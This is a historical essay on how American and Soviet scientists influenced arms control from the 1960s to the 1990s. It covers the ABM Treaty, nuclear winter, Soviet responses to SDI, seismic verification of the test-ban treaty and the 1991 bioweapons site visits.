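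The Americans were private citizens with good connections. In January 1967, when Johnson had to decide whether to build a missile defence, he invited three former presidential science advisers, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists them alongside the military chiefs. Wiesner and Ruina had advised their own government against an ABM system, and Wiesner had attacked the idea in the popular magazine *Look*. This made them more believable in Moscow, because an American who only wanted to talk the Soviet Union out of its defence would have had no reason to campaign against an American one.

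The leading figure on the Soviet side was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the main nuclear research centre. Lev Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who led Pugwash for decades, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994) that the Academy was then very powerful and partly responsible for military work. Much of this history depends on the recollections of elderly men, which can be wrong; Rotblat, for example, dated Millionshchikov's death to 1982 instead of 1973.

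Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped change their government's position after the 1964 talks, though not quickly. Millionshchikov later said that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's proposal without thinking it worth analysing. He said that after the destruction of the Second World War, they could not have defended the proposal to their public or to themselves.

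### Kosygin at Glassboro

In his budget message of January 1967, quoted in a statement held by the Ford Library, Johnson put off deployment, promised talks with Moscow, and said he would reconsider if they failed. In March, Cleveland (1967) told the NATO allies in his *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council* that the Soviet Union had agreed to explore the question.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had already said at a press conference in London that February that a defensive system might well cost more than an offensive one, but that its purpose was to save lives. He met Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, and over lunch McNamara explained to him why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

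In *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Read reports that Kosygin accused McNamara of a commercial approach and said he was still shocked to hear him call offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson wanted a date for McNamara to meet Soviet representatives. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin replied that the Americans seemed to want talks on defensive systems alone, which he could not accept. Johnson assured him that they wanted to discuss offensive weapons too. An official study at the Reagan Library titles its account of these discussions "Talking Past One Another".

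In London, Kosygin had more or less granted the comparison of costs, although his refusal is often described as a failure to understand the argument. He objected to the conclusions drawn from it. He valued limiting damage more than McNamara did, or said he did. He also had a strategic reason to refuse, even if he accepted every step of the cost-exchange argument. In June 1967 the Soviet Union was deploying a defence and the United States was not, so a ban on defences alone would have stopped only the Soviet programme and left the American lead in missiles untouched.

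At least one Soviet weapons designer did accept it. A month after Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped invent the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership that a country could not defend itself against a massive missile attack by a rival of similar wealth. He urged Moscow to accept the American offer. He also asked permission to make the argument in the press, but the leadership refused. The historian Gennady Gorelik later published the letter.

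### Moscow, December 1967

McNamara explained in his San Francisco speech why a heavy missile defence would be futile, but he ended by announcing a light one, later called Sentinel, which he said was meant to counter China's few missiles. Soviet contacts told Americans privately that they suspected it was meant to counter Soviet missiles.

Doty's group had been trying to arrange another meeting with the Soviet scientists since 1966. The National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) reports that a Soviet official said the eventual approval was "from the top". According to an informal CIA comment in the same file, Soviet scientists had favoured talks all year and complained of opposition from the military, who seemed to have influence with Kosygin.

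Seven Americans, including Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, went to Moscow for three days at the end of December. The Soviet side included officials and military officers as well as scientists. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development. The silent observers included another official of that commission, a KGB colonel, and Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who handled arms control for the General Staff. The American argument therefore directly reached people who worked on Soviet weapons policy.

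*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the talks, shows that the senior Soviet participants still disputed the central claim. Shchukin asked whether the Americans were saying that Soviet defences had triggered the MIRV, and said that he disagreed. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, answered that they had, and that the Poseidon missile and other multiple-warhead missiles were the American response to ABM. Two days later Anatoly Blagonravov, a specialist in rocketry, replied that engineers would go on improving missiles whatever the other side did about defence, though he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Shchukin repeated at length that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. He also mocked the idea of a "thin" system, saying that if it did not affect the balance, it would be a cobweb and stop nothing.

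Rathjens's answer drew on official guidance as well as technical reasoning. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) describes a briefing three weeks earlier at which American officials told the scientists that they could properly explain the MIRV as a reaction to uncertainty about the Moscow defence and the "Tallinn line", a chain of missile sites across the western Soviet Union. In Moscow, Rathjens asked whether the Tallinn line was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both, and no Soviet participant answered him. US intelligence later concluded that it was meant to stop bombers. If a Soviet official had explained this convincingly in 1967, the explanation might have done more to restrain American weapons than Ruina's argument did to restrain Soviet ones.

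The Soviet participants were pleased that the Americans, who had wanted to ban defences alone, were now ready to discuss offence and defence together. Millionshchikov, Shchukin and the historian Vladimir Khvostov all remarked on the change. Wiesner's discussion paper said that the Soviet side had always preferred this approach and that the Americans now agreed. Still, Millionshchikov would not yet take the questions to his government. He said a leader would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers. The two sides agreed on a list of questions for further study, the first of which was whether they could find acceptable limits on ABM defences.

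### From refusal to treaty

On 27 June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August kept the talks from starting, and Johnson's hopes for them then faded, according to a State Department history. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened under President Nixon in Helsinki in November 1969. Shchukin was a member of the Soviet delegation.

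The Soviet delegation's chief, Vladimir Semenov, said at the start that a country struck first would still be able to strike back, so starting a nuclear war would be suicide. This was close to McNamara's language. In the spring of 1970 the Soviet side quickly accepted an American suggestion to limit defences to the two capitals, and that December it proposed a treaty on defences alone, which Kosygin had rejected at Glassboro. This time the Americans insisted on including offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to concentrate on an ABM treaty while also working out some limits on offensive missiles.

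Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country.

### Why Moscow changed its position

The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista have made the best-known case for the influence of experts. Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that American strategists and scientists formed an "epistemic community", a network of specialists with shared beliefs about cause and effect, who first won over their own government and then spread their ideas to Soviet counterparts. Evangelista looked more closely at the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argued that few people could reach the leaders of such a centralised state, but those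 who did could change policy greatly. Kubbig makes the strongest claim in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996), crediting the Americans in Pugwash and the Doty group with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position.

The December 1967 record shows that the Americans had an audience of the right people, one of whom later negotiated the treaty. In 1983, a later group of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues about President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* reports that the scientists recalled American physicists persuading senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s. But they were asking those colleagues for help, so they had a reason to give the Americans generous credit. No published Soviet record shows a leader citing the American argument as a reason to accept the treaty.

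Soviet engineers also had their own evidence. An earlier *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that between 16 and 32 launchers around Moscow would be working by 1967 or 1968. Soviet planners had intended 128 and stopped at 64. The system could not cope with many warheads at once or reliably distinguish them from decoys, and senior Soviet officers admitted publicly in February 1967 that their defences would not stop every missile. If Soviet leaders had learned this from their own tests, they did not need Ruina to tell them. But poor performance explains only why they would build less, which they could have done without a treaty, and many of them might have preferred to keep working on something better.

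Cost is the weakest explanation on the available evidence. At the December 1967 briefing, Foy Kohler of the State Department, a former ambassador to Moscow, said Kosygin was conscious of costs but doubted that Brezhnev and the military were. Yet Kosygin had called the American case too commercial, and Soviet spending on offensive missiles kept rising.

The American programme does explain why Moscow wanted a treaty. The US Senate voted to fund Sentinel three days before Gromyko's announcement. That was very little time for the Soviet leadership to reverse itself, so the vote may have affected only the timing, but Moscow had known since September 1967 that deployment was coming. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was to protect missile fields and used more advanced technology than the Moscow system. A ban on defences alone had been a bad bargain for Kosygin in 1967,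 but by 1970 it was a good one for the Soviet side because it would have stopped a better American system and let the Soviet missile build-up continue. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, regarded Safeguard as the reason Moscow negotiated seriously, although he had an interest in saying so while Congress was threatening to cut it.

Parity also fits the timing. When the Americans first proposed talks, the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and any freeze would have made that gap permanent. By late 1969 it had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. The 1972 agreements recognised the Soviet Union as an equal, which was worth having in itself.

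The expert argument and the American programme probably worked together to produce the treaty. Soviet leaders had little reason to give up a weapon the Americans lacked until the United States began building Safeguard. But without the expert argument, they might have responded to Safeguard by building a bigger defence of their own, as they had started to do in the early 1960s. The evidence for the programme's influence is stronger, because the programme accounts for both the refusal of 1967 and the offer of 1970. The scientists' best claim to influence is that they led the officials who later had to draft a ban to see one as possible.

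### More warheads on both sides

If the treaty had been based on a shared belief in the action-reaction argument, limits on defence should have slowed the growth of offence. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that slower offensive growth was one of the treaty's benefits. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty mainly as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat, a rather different aim from McNamara's.

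The offensive build-up continued after the treaty. The Interim Agreement signed with it froze missile launchers, with land-based ones held at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but did not limit warheads. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, officially to get through Soviet defences, and kept adding them after the treaty had restricted those defences to a level that any large attack would overwhelm. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and had them in service by 1975. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), an American paper prepared for the signing, predicted critics would complain that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in missile numbers.

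Blagonravov was therefore largely right that engineers would improve missiles whether or not there were defences to overcome. Both countries might still have built even more if each had faced a large missile defence, and the cost-exchange argument requires only that they would have.

The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of finishing it, while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow and later rebuilt it. This doesn't prove that Soviet leaders disbelieved the argument against missile defence, since the Moscow system had some use against the much smaller forces of China, Britain and France, as the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* point out. But by the later 1970s American intelligence estimates held that Moscow had never accepted mutual vulnerability and meant to "fight, survive, and win" a nuclear war. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces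 that view partly to a panel of outside critics known as Team B, and argues that the Soviet advantage they feared did not exist.

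## Nuclear winter, missile defence in space and test monitoring, 1983 to 1988

In 1983, officials in Washington worried that Moscow meant to win a nuclear war. That year, five American scientists published calculations suggesting that a country that launched a nuclear attack might not survive even if its enemy never fired back. Later in the decade, American and Soviet scientists compared their analyses of missile defence in space and put seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site.

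### Smoke and sunlight

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated the smoke's effect on the climate in *Nuclear winter* (1983), usually known as TTAPS after their initials.

The group adapted computer models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. They began with a list of explosions and targets and estimated how much dust and soot each explosion would send up, and how high. They then calculated how the particles would spread and fall out, how much sunlight would get past them, and how cold the ground would become. Soot absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the smoky air warms while the ground cools.

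Direct sunlight falls off exponentially as smoke thickens. The fraction that gets through is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, measures how much smoke lies in the sun's path. That is 37% when τ is 1, 5% when it is 3 and 0.2% when it is 6. The result is therefore very sensitive to the amount of smoke the fires would produce, which was one of the hardest things to estimate.

The main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, dust and smoke circled the earth within one to two weeks. Average light fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. An attack of only 100 megatons, all on cities, gave a similar result because cities contain so much fuel.

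The climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with the same average sunlight all year and no winds to bring warmth from the oceans. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the 1983 results as first-order estimates and restated them as an average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land, with 30 to 35°C deep inside the continents.

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran a three-dimensional model in 1983 and also found severe cooling. The Soviet government now had a finding from its own scientists as well as the American warning. But Aleksandrov had worked with climate modellers in the United States, his program was based on an American one, and he took his smoke estimates from the TTAPS group. He checked how the climate would respond to a given amount of smoke, but not whether a war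 would produce that much.

Better models soon gave milder forecasts. In 1986 the American climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that, once a model included winds, ocean heat and rain, the cooling after a summer war looked more like autumn than winter. In 2007 a team that included Stenchikov partly reversed this conclusion, finding that sun-heated smoke would rise above the rain and could cool the earth for years.

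### Whether nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act. He said this about fifteen years after the events, and his account reflected well on both him and the scientists.

The evidence from the time is weaker. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Gorbachev drew a lesson about nuclear war in a televised speech in May 1986, but he drew it from the Chernobyl reactor accident of the previous month. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs Soviet arms decisions of the 1980s from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. He does not mention nuclear winter, but his subject is missile defence and he had no particular reason to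 look for it.

Gorbachev also had less to learn from TTAPS than his later remark implies. Malenkov had said in 1954 that a world war would destroy civilisation, and Gorbachev could believe that without a climate model. TTAPS added the idea that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker. That would matter a great deal to a leader considering a first strike, but there is no good evidence that Gorbachev ever considered one.

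American officials suspected that Moscow was using the finding without believing it. Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defence, concluded in a 1985 report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency that Soviet work on nuclear winter was mostly derivative and that Moscow was exploiting the idea for propaganda. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB had invented the idea. That can't be right, since the main studies came from Western scientists whose methods anyone could inspect. Gouré's charge is more plausible, but Moscow could have believed the finding and still used it as propaganda.

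The publicity in the United States added to the suspicion. The TTAPS group announced its results at a Washington conference more than seven weeks before the journal *Science* published them. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes someone involved in the publicity as saying that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted coverage, needed something else to write about. Sagan (1983) also drew a policy conclusion from the science, that the world's strategic arsenals would have to shrink to a small percentage of their size. The Pentagon instead told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

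### What Soviet scientists found out about Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on weapons, some of them based in space, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The ABM Treaty of 1972 had banned large missile defences, and Soviet leaders concluded that Reagan wanted to weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

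The commission that oversaw Soviet weapons development asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, to assess beam weapons such as lasers. According to Podvig, the group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already spent much of the 1970s on a laser to destroy warheads, and had given it up in 1978 because it did not perform well enough.

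Velikhov also organised a public study with Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on the United States. They worked closely with American scientists, many of whom were publishing their own criticisms of SDI. In this case the technical information came largely from private Americans who opposed the programme, while the US government made much more optimistic claims for it.

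Their studies and later Soviet programmes described several ways to defeat a defence in space:

- A laser has to heat a missile's skin until it fails. If the missile spins, the heat spreads around its whole body, over roughly three times the area.
- A faster-burning engine gives the defence less time to fire while the missile is bright, slow and still in one piece.
- Soviet designers studied giving the large SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one.
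- Missiles launched from the ground could destroy the American satellites, which would follow predictable orbits.

Podvig reports a Soviet estimate that a programme consisting mainly of anti-satellite weapons, for attacking SDI's satellites, would cost about 5% as much as a Soviet programme of ground-based missile defences. It would cost less than 1% as much as a Soviet version of SDI centred on space weapons. The estimate compares only Soviet options, so it doesn't show that the countermeasures would have cost less than the American system. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable.

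### From copying the programme to ignoring it

The scientists' findings made little difference at first. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved both expensive programmes. The programmes were meant to develop the technology for a multilayered defence by 1995, though the leadership did not commit to building one. The defence industry had seen a chance to get money for projects that mostly already existed. Velikhov's commission had not helped its own case, since internal reports also recommended further research on beam weapons.

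But the scientists had good access to Gorbachev. Velikhov had travelled with him to London in December 1984, before Gorbachev became leader, and both Velikhov and Sagdeev advised him around his summits with Reagan. They could tell him directly that the Soviet Union did not need a Star Wars of its own.

At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept SDI research in the laboratory. Reagan refused and offered instead to share the finished technology. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this offer seriously from a country that would not even sell him milking machines. Reagan may well have been sincere, but a later president would have had to keep the promise, and Gorbachev could not enforce it.

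Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. Andrei Sakharov returned to Moscow that December after almost seven years of internal exile. In 1967 he had urged the leadership to accept the American offer to limit missile defences. At an international forum in Moscow in February 1987, which Gorbachev also attended, he compared SDI to the Maginot Line, the costly French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI.

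On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would no longer make a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. It put no limits on SDI and required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

Gorbachev still disliked SDI, but he may have changed his estimate of how much he would lose by signing a treaty that didn't limit it. Suppose the INF Treaty is worth V to Moscow and limits on SDI are worth L. If Moscow refuses to sign without the limits, it has a chance c of getting both and otherwise gets neither. Refusing is the better choice only if c(V + L) is greater than V, which means L must be greater than V(1 − c)/c. The limits must be worth more than the treaty if c is one half, and more than four times as much as the treaty if c is one fifth. The scientists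 had given Gorbachev a reason to lower his estimate of L, and Reagan's refusal at Reykjavik had given him a reason to lower his estimate of c.

It is hard to say which of these mattered more. Sakharov's speech came only two weeks before the announcement, but Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, also urged the same step in a memorandum of 25 February, largely on political grounds. The treaty was also attractive in itself because it would remove the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Those missiles could hit Soviet targets with very little warning, and SDI had little bearing on that threat.

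Podvig argues that confidence in the countermeasures helped Soviet leaders go ahead with arms cuts. This argument fits the later talks on long-range missiles better than the February decision, because the leadership approved the detailed countermeasure programmes only in August 1987. In February, Gorbachev had the scientists' general finding but not yet a plan for acting on it.

The fate of the Soviet space weapons is better evidence that the leadership changed its mind. In 1985 it had ordered engineers to hurry a test version of a laser battle station into orbit. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard experiments that looked like weapons tests. The stripped-down spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and by September work on its successor had stopped. The defence industry had badly wanted the project, but Podvig thinks the leadership now saw it as an obstacle to an agreement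 with the United States.

### The claim that SDI forced Soviet concessions

Many American writers credit SDI with the opposite effect, arguing that Soviet leaders saw they could not match American technology and had to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believed that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The Soviet side was hard to check for a long time. Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* notes that the literature on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources.

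SDI plainly alarmed Soviet leaders, and Gorbachev offered large cuts at Reykjavik in return for limits on it, which gives some support to the view that fear of SDI forced the INF Treaty. But Podvig finds no sign in the documents that Soviet leaders saw their missiles as something to trade for such limits. He argues that Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. The records of 1987 are also evidence against the view, because they show the leadership losing interest in missile defence and becoming more confident that it could beat the American system, when its fear should have been growing.

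Podvig also doubts that SDI strained the Soviet economy. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response had begun before 1983, and most of the others never got beyond paper studies. He therefore thinks that SDI delayed arms control. In an earlier, shorter article, he had already called SDI "counterproductive as a bargaining chip" (Podvig 2013).

Soviet scientists had persuaded their government not to copy SDI by arguing that it was easy to counter. That finding also encouraged the Soviet Union to build new weapons. In 1990 it flight-tested a vehicle that glided through the atmosphere to get around missile defences, which Russia tested again in 2004. It also put an improved anti-satellite system into service in 1991.

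### How to measure a Soviet bomb from outside the country

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for sixteen years, but both governments said they would keep to it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Most of the evidence was seismic. Analysts measured a test's magnitude from stations outside the Soviet Union and converted it into a yield with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. But Soviet tests produced larger magnitudes than Nevada tests of the same yield, because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States had known about this problem since 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the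 Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed to correct for the difference, but they chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure they never underestimated a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that this made legal tests near the limit look like violations.

The measurements also had random error, which seismologists express as a factor. With a factor of 2, 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between half and twice its true size. If analysts combine Z independent methods that each have a factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5.

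| Method | Factor | 95% range for a true 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| One type of wave, from outside the country | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several types of wave combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic methods after calibration with tests of known size | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the accusations. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit, a pattern one would expect if both countries were obeying the treaty. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, had also argued that the Soviet Union was complying, and he explained this to a wider audience in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987).

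### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Khrushchev had resisted foreign inspectors, but by 1979 his successors had accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States then withdrew it because of export controls that followed the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, and his officials continued to question whether anyone could verify a ban.

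In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the test site near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) called the Soviet approval unprecedented. University seismologists had the first station running on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) names Velikhov as one of the two Soviet scientists who led the arrangements. Private foundations paid for most of the American share. The agreement also provided for three matching stations near the Nevada test site.

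The teams used instruments placed on granite and in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to measure background noise in the ground and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Within two weeks they had recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away, including the rapid vibrations that distant stations usually miss and that help analysts tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet side later set off chemical explosions of known size for them. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton blast from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

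The stations showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners work close to one of its most secret sites, which many Americans had doubted. But they did not show whether it was keeping to the 150-kiloton limit, because the Soviet Union did not resume nuclear testing until February 1987 and then had the Americans switch off their instruments during tests. Experts also disagreed about how far results from Kazakhstan applied to the rest of such a large country.

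### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which required American technicians at the test site. They would lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the rate of shortening is used to calculate the yield. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, although an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

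In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using the kind of distant measurement that American officials had called unreliable, estimated 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, which was reasonable because, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a legal test could easily give such a reading. American officials had been less generous about similar readings from Soviet tests.

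The experiment therefore undermined the American claim that CORRTEX was much more accurate than seismology. One explosion could not settle the matter, but in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. Ringdal (1989) and others compared them with readings from an array of seismometers in Norway, and for four of the more recent explosions the two sets agreed to within a factor of 1.3. The American government refused to release the yields that Moscow had officially given it, even though Moscow had agreed to their release.

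In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" them. The Senate approved the treaty that September, after the two governments had negotiated new rules for checking compliance.

### Who had to convince Gorbachev and Reagan

Gorbachev had to believe that SDI would not work well enough to threaten him. Like Ruina and Wiesner in the 1960s, the American scientists who argued this gained credibility by opposing their own government's programme. But Gorbachev could also hear it from Velikhov, who had access to secret Soviet research. Much of the defence industry had a financial interest in telling him otherwise. He also wanted arms cuts, and the finding gave him a way to get them without first winning the argument over SDI.

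Reagan had to believe that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 150-kiloton limit and that seismologists could tell whether it was. Here, too, the evidence came from his own side. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had good reason to want testing to continue, was one of the first groups to study the statistics. In February 1987 its verification chief told the Senate that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. But in June 1988 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still told Congress that violations were likely.

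Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration kept making the accusation because it wanted to keep testing. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete ban, and talks about it would therefore use up time. This may not have been Reagan's own motive, and officials could sincerely worry about small secret tests, which were still hard to identify. But doubts about seismology cannot fully explain the policy. The United States carried out more than a dozen nuclear tests after the last Soviet one in October 1990, and stopped only when Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992.

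## Bioweapons visits and US–China nuclear laboratory exchanges, 1991 to 1999

Germ weapons are harder to detect than nuclear tests, because a factory that makes them looks much like one that makes vaccines. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in the world. Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug agency, ran much of it.

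In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The historian Milton Leitenberg writes in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that in March 1990 Washington and London jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. They kept pressing, and that autumn the three governments agreed to visit some of each other's laboratories.

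### Salt in Leningrad and Maryland

Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's second-in-command, hosted the American and British team in January 1991 and went to the United States with the Soviet team that December. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), describes how Soviet officials prepared for the January visit. They chose four institutes they thought they could risk opening, had the most sensitive laboratories disinfected, and planned to use up the visitors' time with slow drives, long speeches and plenty of drink.

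The visitors saw a good deal despite their hosts' obstruction. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the leader of the British group, Christopher Davis, asked to enter a building he had picked out on a map. His guide said the light bulb was out and then tried to grab his torch. When Davis lit the room, he saw dents in the walls that looked like damage from explosives. The guide said builders had made them with hammers while fitting the door. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, the visitors saw fermenters larger than any Western company would use for vaccines. Their hosts kept them on the ground floor, away from the smallpox and Ebola laboratories upstairs, and dissuaded them from taking samples. When someone in Leningrad asked about a large milling machine left over from weapons work, a Soviet official said it was for salt.

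Davis told Alibek over dinner that he believed none of it. The team still had strong suspicions but no proof, and Pasechnik had already told them most of what they suspected.

Soviet specialists had long assumed that the Americans were cheating too, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Before the return visit, a military intelligence officer showed the Soviet team satellite photographs of suspicious structures. One structure, a round building at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old American programme, looked like a test chamber. The Americans drove the team there and showed them a heap of greyish powder, which they said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed that it was salt.

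Neither the Soviet official's false answer about salt in Leningrad nor the Americans' true answer in Maryland was strong evidence by itself. The colonel believed the Americans because he could taste the powder.

Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in Alibek's programme. The other sites gave the same impression. At Dugway, in Utah, the buildings were laid out like part of a Soviet weapons plant, but they held no animals or cages and the doors had rusted. At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, Alibek found a notebook from 1973 in the dust beside some old waste tanks. Biologists were doing research useful for organ transplants in a plant that had once filled bomblets with germs. The last stop was a vaccine centre in Pennsylvania with no military past.

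Alibek concluded that the United States no longer had an offensive programme. He admitted that four visits arranged in advance could not rule out a secret site elsewhere, but the team had chosen these places because Soviet intelligence thought them suspicious. He had also directed Biopreparat's own concealment for several years, so he knew what to look for.

### How the finding changed on its way to the Kremlin

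Some of his companions disagreed. The head of the military group called the trip "eyewash", and another officer climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower. Before the team left, Biopreparat's director, General Yury Kalinin, had told one member, Grigory Shcherbakov, to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever he saw. The team's ten-page report contained no such evidence, so Kalinin and Shcherbakov attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved the American programme still existed. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the army's germ weapons directorate that Russia continue offensive research.

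There are reasons to be careful with this account, which is Alibek's. He heard about Kalinin's order second-hand, from Shcherbakov. He had come to despise Kalinin, and after defecting in 1992 he worked in American biotechnology. Some of his dates are also wrong. He puts the start of the 1991 Gulf War on the day before the visitors' farewell dinner, but by his own timetable it must have begun several days earlier.

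Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials had known all along that the US programme had stopped, but kept telling their own scientists otherwise to motivate them. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, disagree with him about what Soviet leaders believed. American intelligence had spread false stories of a continuing US programme after 1969. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue these stories seem to have led Soviet officials to produce more anthrax weapons.

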